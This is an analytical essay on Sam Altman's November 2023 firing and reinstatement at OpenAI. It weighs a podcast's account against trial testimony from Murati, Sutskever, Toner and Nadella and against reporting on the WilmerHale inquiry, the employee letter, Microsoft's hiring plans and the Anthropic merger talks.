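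Toner and McCauley made an independent investigation a condition of leaving the board, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the New Yorker article. The new board hired WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI announced the outcome on 8 March 2024. The company said the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It also criticised them for acting without a full inquiry and without letting him respond.

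The findings are closer to the directors' account than OpenAI suggested by treating them as a vindication of Altman. The directors had said they could no longer trust him, and WilmerHale agreed that trust had broken down. Conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one. In its statement, OpenAI did not say whether Altman had misled the board about the Startup Fund, the GPT-4 features or McCauley's opinion of Toner.

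OpenAI has never published a full report on WilmerHale's inquiry, and it seems that nobody wrote one. According to the New Yorker investigation, WilmerHale only briefed two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, orally. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency. The investigators appeared to be looking mainly for clear criminality, which the directors had never accused Altman of.

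McCauley had doubts about Taylor as well. She testified that Altman had proposed him for the board before the firing, and that she was concerned about his ability to make decisions without favoring Altman. She recalled that Taylor may have raised the problem himself when D'Angelo interviewed him, by saying he had known Altman for a very long time.

Altman told The New Yorker he believed everyone who joined the board after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members said the doubts about the review could lead to another investigation.

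## Why was Altman back within days?

The directors had reasons for firing Altman but made almost none of them public. By Monday they had lost the support of the staff, their interim chief executive and Sutskever. In Episode 4, Linebaugh explains Altman's return by saying the directors underestimated how many people would want him back. The trial evidence supports this, and it indicates that Murati and Nadella, whom she leaves out of the episode, played large parts.

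### Silence from the board

The board issued a second statement on Sunday. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes the directors as saying that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They still gave no example, but Linebaugh is slightly unfair to say that the board went quiet after Friday's announcement.

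Altman and Brockman may have been less reserved than the directors. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the board had heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup." If the calls happened, the employees who received them had heard very little from the directors that could counter that account.

Khosla told Altman he would support him before knowing why the board had acted. Altman had many such friends, and Jin calls him "a sort of master connector" who gives people access to business, government and the media. But none of these friends had a vote on the nonprofit board, and Khosla credits the employees with Altman's return. He says it is very hard for a board to assert its will "whenever a team is behind a leader".

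The directors also wavered more than the podcast suggests. Linebaugh describes them as "forging ahead to a future without Altman", but Field and Lopatto report that Altman told the jury he'd had calls with board members about coming back. On Sunday night he texted Murati to ask why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back."

### The employee letter

On Monday, about 500 employees wrote to the board that they would follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had promised a job to anyone at OpenAI who wanted one. OpenAI later said that more than 95 per cent of its 770 employees had signed the letter. Field puts the final number above 750, or about 97 per cent. The signatories also objected to how the directors had fired Altman, writing that the process had "jeopardized all of this work".

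Hagey gives two motives for employees' support of Altman. They found him inspiring and thought they were building one of the most important products in the history of technology. They were also about to get rich. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, which would let employees sell their shares at a company valuation of almost $90 billion, and the firing put it on hold. Hagey doesn't say which motive mattered more, and we can't tell from the signatures, because either motive alone could have led an employee to sign.

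Rosie Campbell signed the threat to join Microsoft for another reason. She worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and testified for Musk on 7 May 2026. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She had understood that his return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". Campbell is one of more than 750 signatories, and she later left because of the company's direction on safety, so she may not be typical. Still, her testimony is a reason not to count every signature as a vote of confidence in Altman.

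The letter was probably less spontaneous than it sounds in the podcast. Altman asked Murati by text whether it was time to send it to the board, so he knew about it in advance and seems to have had some say in the timing, though this does not mean he organised it. Murati told him it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

### Microsoft's offer of jobs

The strength of the employees' threat to leave depended on Microsoft's offer to hire them. In Episode 4, Microsoft hears of the firing a couple of minutes before the public and hires Altman and Brockman after efforts to reinstate them fail. Court documents described by GeekWire place Microsoft's involvement earlier in both cases. Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, about the firing 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman, and Microsoft started preparing to hire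 him while he was still negotiating to come back.

On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By evening, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to file when the state office opened on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could use the subsidiary to "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Nadella sent Smith's message to Altman, who replied "kk".

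Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million for each of the 770 employees. That was enough to match their pay and the shares they had not yet earned. Without a promise like this, employees who left would have given up their OpenAI shares just as they were about to sell some. It is unclear how many signatories knew the figure, but Microsoft's willingness to spend that much made their threat to leave far more believable.

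Nadella told the jury on 11 May 2026 that he had been "very worried that the employees were all going to leave en masse", according to The American Bazaar. He wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He preferred a working OpenAI, and had said in his deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing".

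He also testified that he asked why the board had fired Altman and never got a specific reason. Molo suggested that he already had the reason from the announcement, in which the directors called Altman "not consistently candid". Lopatto was unconvinced, because she remembered how much people had speculated about what the phrase meant. Her argument is stronger. The directors may have had good reasons to keep the details from the public, but it is hard to see what they gained by keeping them from the company that supplied OpenAI's computing power.

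Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to People Matters. McCauley had testified only that Nadella seemed interested in bringing back the old leadership, and by his own account Nadella was trying to help Altman return. These accounts are compatible. Nadella had offered to hire the entire staff, so he could leave the directors to work out what would happen if they refused to reinstate Altman.

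### Murati changes course

The directors told Murati on Thursday night that they were about to fire Altman and make her interim chief executive. She had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, so they had some reason to expect her support, but she pressed them for a fuller justification. Her texts suggest that she rehired Altman while she was interim chief executive. He asked whether D'Angelo knew she had rehired him, and she said yes.

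Lawyers showed the court 78 texts that she and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning. When he asked whether things were going well or badly, she answered, "Directionally very bad." She told him that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons and the issues with you", but that they wanted someone else in the job that night. She described Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as a "rando twitch guy", and said she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

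Murati was the first to sign the employee letter, which also criticised the board for replacing her. Early on Monday she texted Scott that she and her colleagues were "close to having the board resign". She later asked Nadella to make a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk.

In her deposition, Toner called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her complaints had influenced the board. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the directors could "legitimize" the firing, and did not see that they needed her to do so.

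This is a fair criticism of what Murati kept from the staff. An employee who knew that the chief technology officer was a main source of the complaints might have hesitated to call the firing baseless. But as far as the testimony shows, Murati never promised to defend a decision she had not made. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports her testimony that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". That was reason enough to want Altman back, whatever she thought of his management. Her wish to keep him is harder to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony that the two of them had long discussed removing him.

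### The merger talks with Anthropic

Episode 4 does not mention that the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever said in his deposition that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call that weekend, probably on Saturday. Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The directors then had a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

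Sutskever did not know what the obstacles to the merger were. Microsoft may have been one. A 2019 agreement, described in an internal OpenAI memo, required Microsoft's approval for any merger, and by that Saturday Microsoft was preparing to help Altman.

Sutskever said he had been "very unhappy" about the idea of merging with Anthropic, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. When his testimony came out, Toner wrote in a public post that she had not made the call with Anthropic happen and that he was wrong about the other directors supporting a merger, as quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. In her deposition, she called a merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Field and Lopatto. She also said that the directors had discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI.

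Toner's two statements are consistent, since a director can consider a merger without supporting it. Sutskever, who hated the idea, may have mistaken her willingness to discuss it for enthusiasm. He was also unsure which side had approached the other. Toner and Sutskever agree that the directors took the proposal seriously enough to talk to Anthropic, and that alone would have alarmed many people at OpenAI.

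OpenAI's lawyer also asked Sutskever about something Toner said at a meeting after the firing. OpenAI's executives had told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and putting it "even more directly than that". His recollection fits Murati's text to Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit.

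Toner's remark is defensible as a statement about the nonprofit. The board's duty was to humanity, so there had to be some circumstances in which it should let the company fail. Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" where Toner would be right, but he thought the answer that weekend was "definitely 'No'". Nothing the directors had accused Altman of was extreme enough to make losing OpenAI look like the safer choice, and the executives in the room were being asked to accept the loss of their own company.

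### Sutskever changes sides

Seetharaman describes Sutskever's reversal as the result of personal pressure. Employees bombarded him with messages asking why he had done it. Late on Sunday night, Brockman's wife, Anna, cried and pleaded with him in OpenAI's lobby to reconsider. Sutskever had officiated at the Brockmans' wedding in the company's offices. By Monday he had signed the letter and posted that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions.

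In court, Sutskever gave a different reason. *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he had come to think OpenAI would not survive unless he backed Altman's return. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reports that he called his change of side a "Hail Mary". The pleas may have moved him too, but they do not explain why he still stood by his memo at the trial. He regretted what the firing was doing to OpenAI but had not changed his mind about Altman.

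Hagey says Sutskever's reversal "suggested that the board really wasn't right". The public probably saw it that way, but Sutskever did not. Musk's lawyers also asked him whether he had worried about losing his OpenAI shares, and he said he had not. His lawyer would not let him say what the shares were worth, so it is hard to judge how much weight to give his denial.

Sutskever badly misjudged the staff. In March 2025, a Journal article by Hagey reported that he was "astounded" by their reaction because he had expected them to cheer. He corrected this in his deposition, saying he had not expected cheers but had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Even directors who expected only indifference had little reason to prepare an explanation for the staff or secure Murati's support beforehand. Sutskever also avoided the internet for most of the weekend, according to Reuters, and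 did not know at first that Microsoft was planning to hire OpenAI's employees.

After Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still outvote him, because the departures of Altman and Brockman had left a board of four. But they had lost the support of the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI, who was also the one who had told Altman he was fired. When Scott asked Murati whether the board was really about to resign, she cited Sutskever's signature as evidence.

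### The terms of Altman's return

The main thing left to negotiate was who would sit on the board. D'Angelo had been trying since Sunday to get the directors to agree on a "configuration", according to Altman's texts to Murati, but Altman and Nadella had told him his version "doesn't work".

On Tuesday, Altman texted with Nadella, Scott and Smith about possible directors. The Microsoft executives considered 14 people. Scott gave Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong strong no", and Nadella pointed out that the investor Bing Gordon had ties to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he objected to both because of their links to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire.

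He said that these were only suggestions, that Altman had started the discussion, and that the board could have ignored him. The outcomes partly support this. Of the 14, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, ever joined OpenAI's board, and that was in March 2024. Smith also thought Larry Summers, the former US treasury secretary, "too risky a proposition", yet Summers got a seat. But although Microsoft had no formal right to choose the nonprofit's directors, Altman sought its consent before settling on Summers, asking the three executives, "can you guys live with it?"

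Molo asked Nadella why none of the directors he suggested had a safety background. Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem and wanted directors with the "maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing. Campbell testified that she worried at the time that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

In the final deal, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Summers and Bret Taylor, who now chairs it, joined D'Angelo. The employees had demanded that the whole board resign, but D'Angelo stayed, so one of the people who had fired Altman would help oversee him. Altman gave up his own seat and accepted an investigation, which Taylor was to handle. "It's bullshit but i want to save this," he texted the Microsoft executives.

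Hagey calls Altman the winner, and his concessions did not last long. Altman rejoined the board in 2024. Sutskever left the company that May, and Summers resigned from the board in November 2025 after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

Linebaugh includes Microsoft's non-voting board seat in the terms announced on Tuesday, but Altman announced the seat eight days later, on 29 November. Microsoft's representative could attend board meetings and see confidential information, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to take non-voting, observer position on OpenAI's board* (2023).
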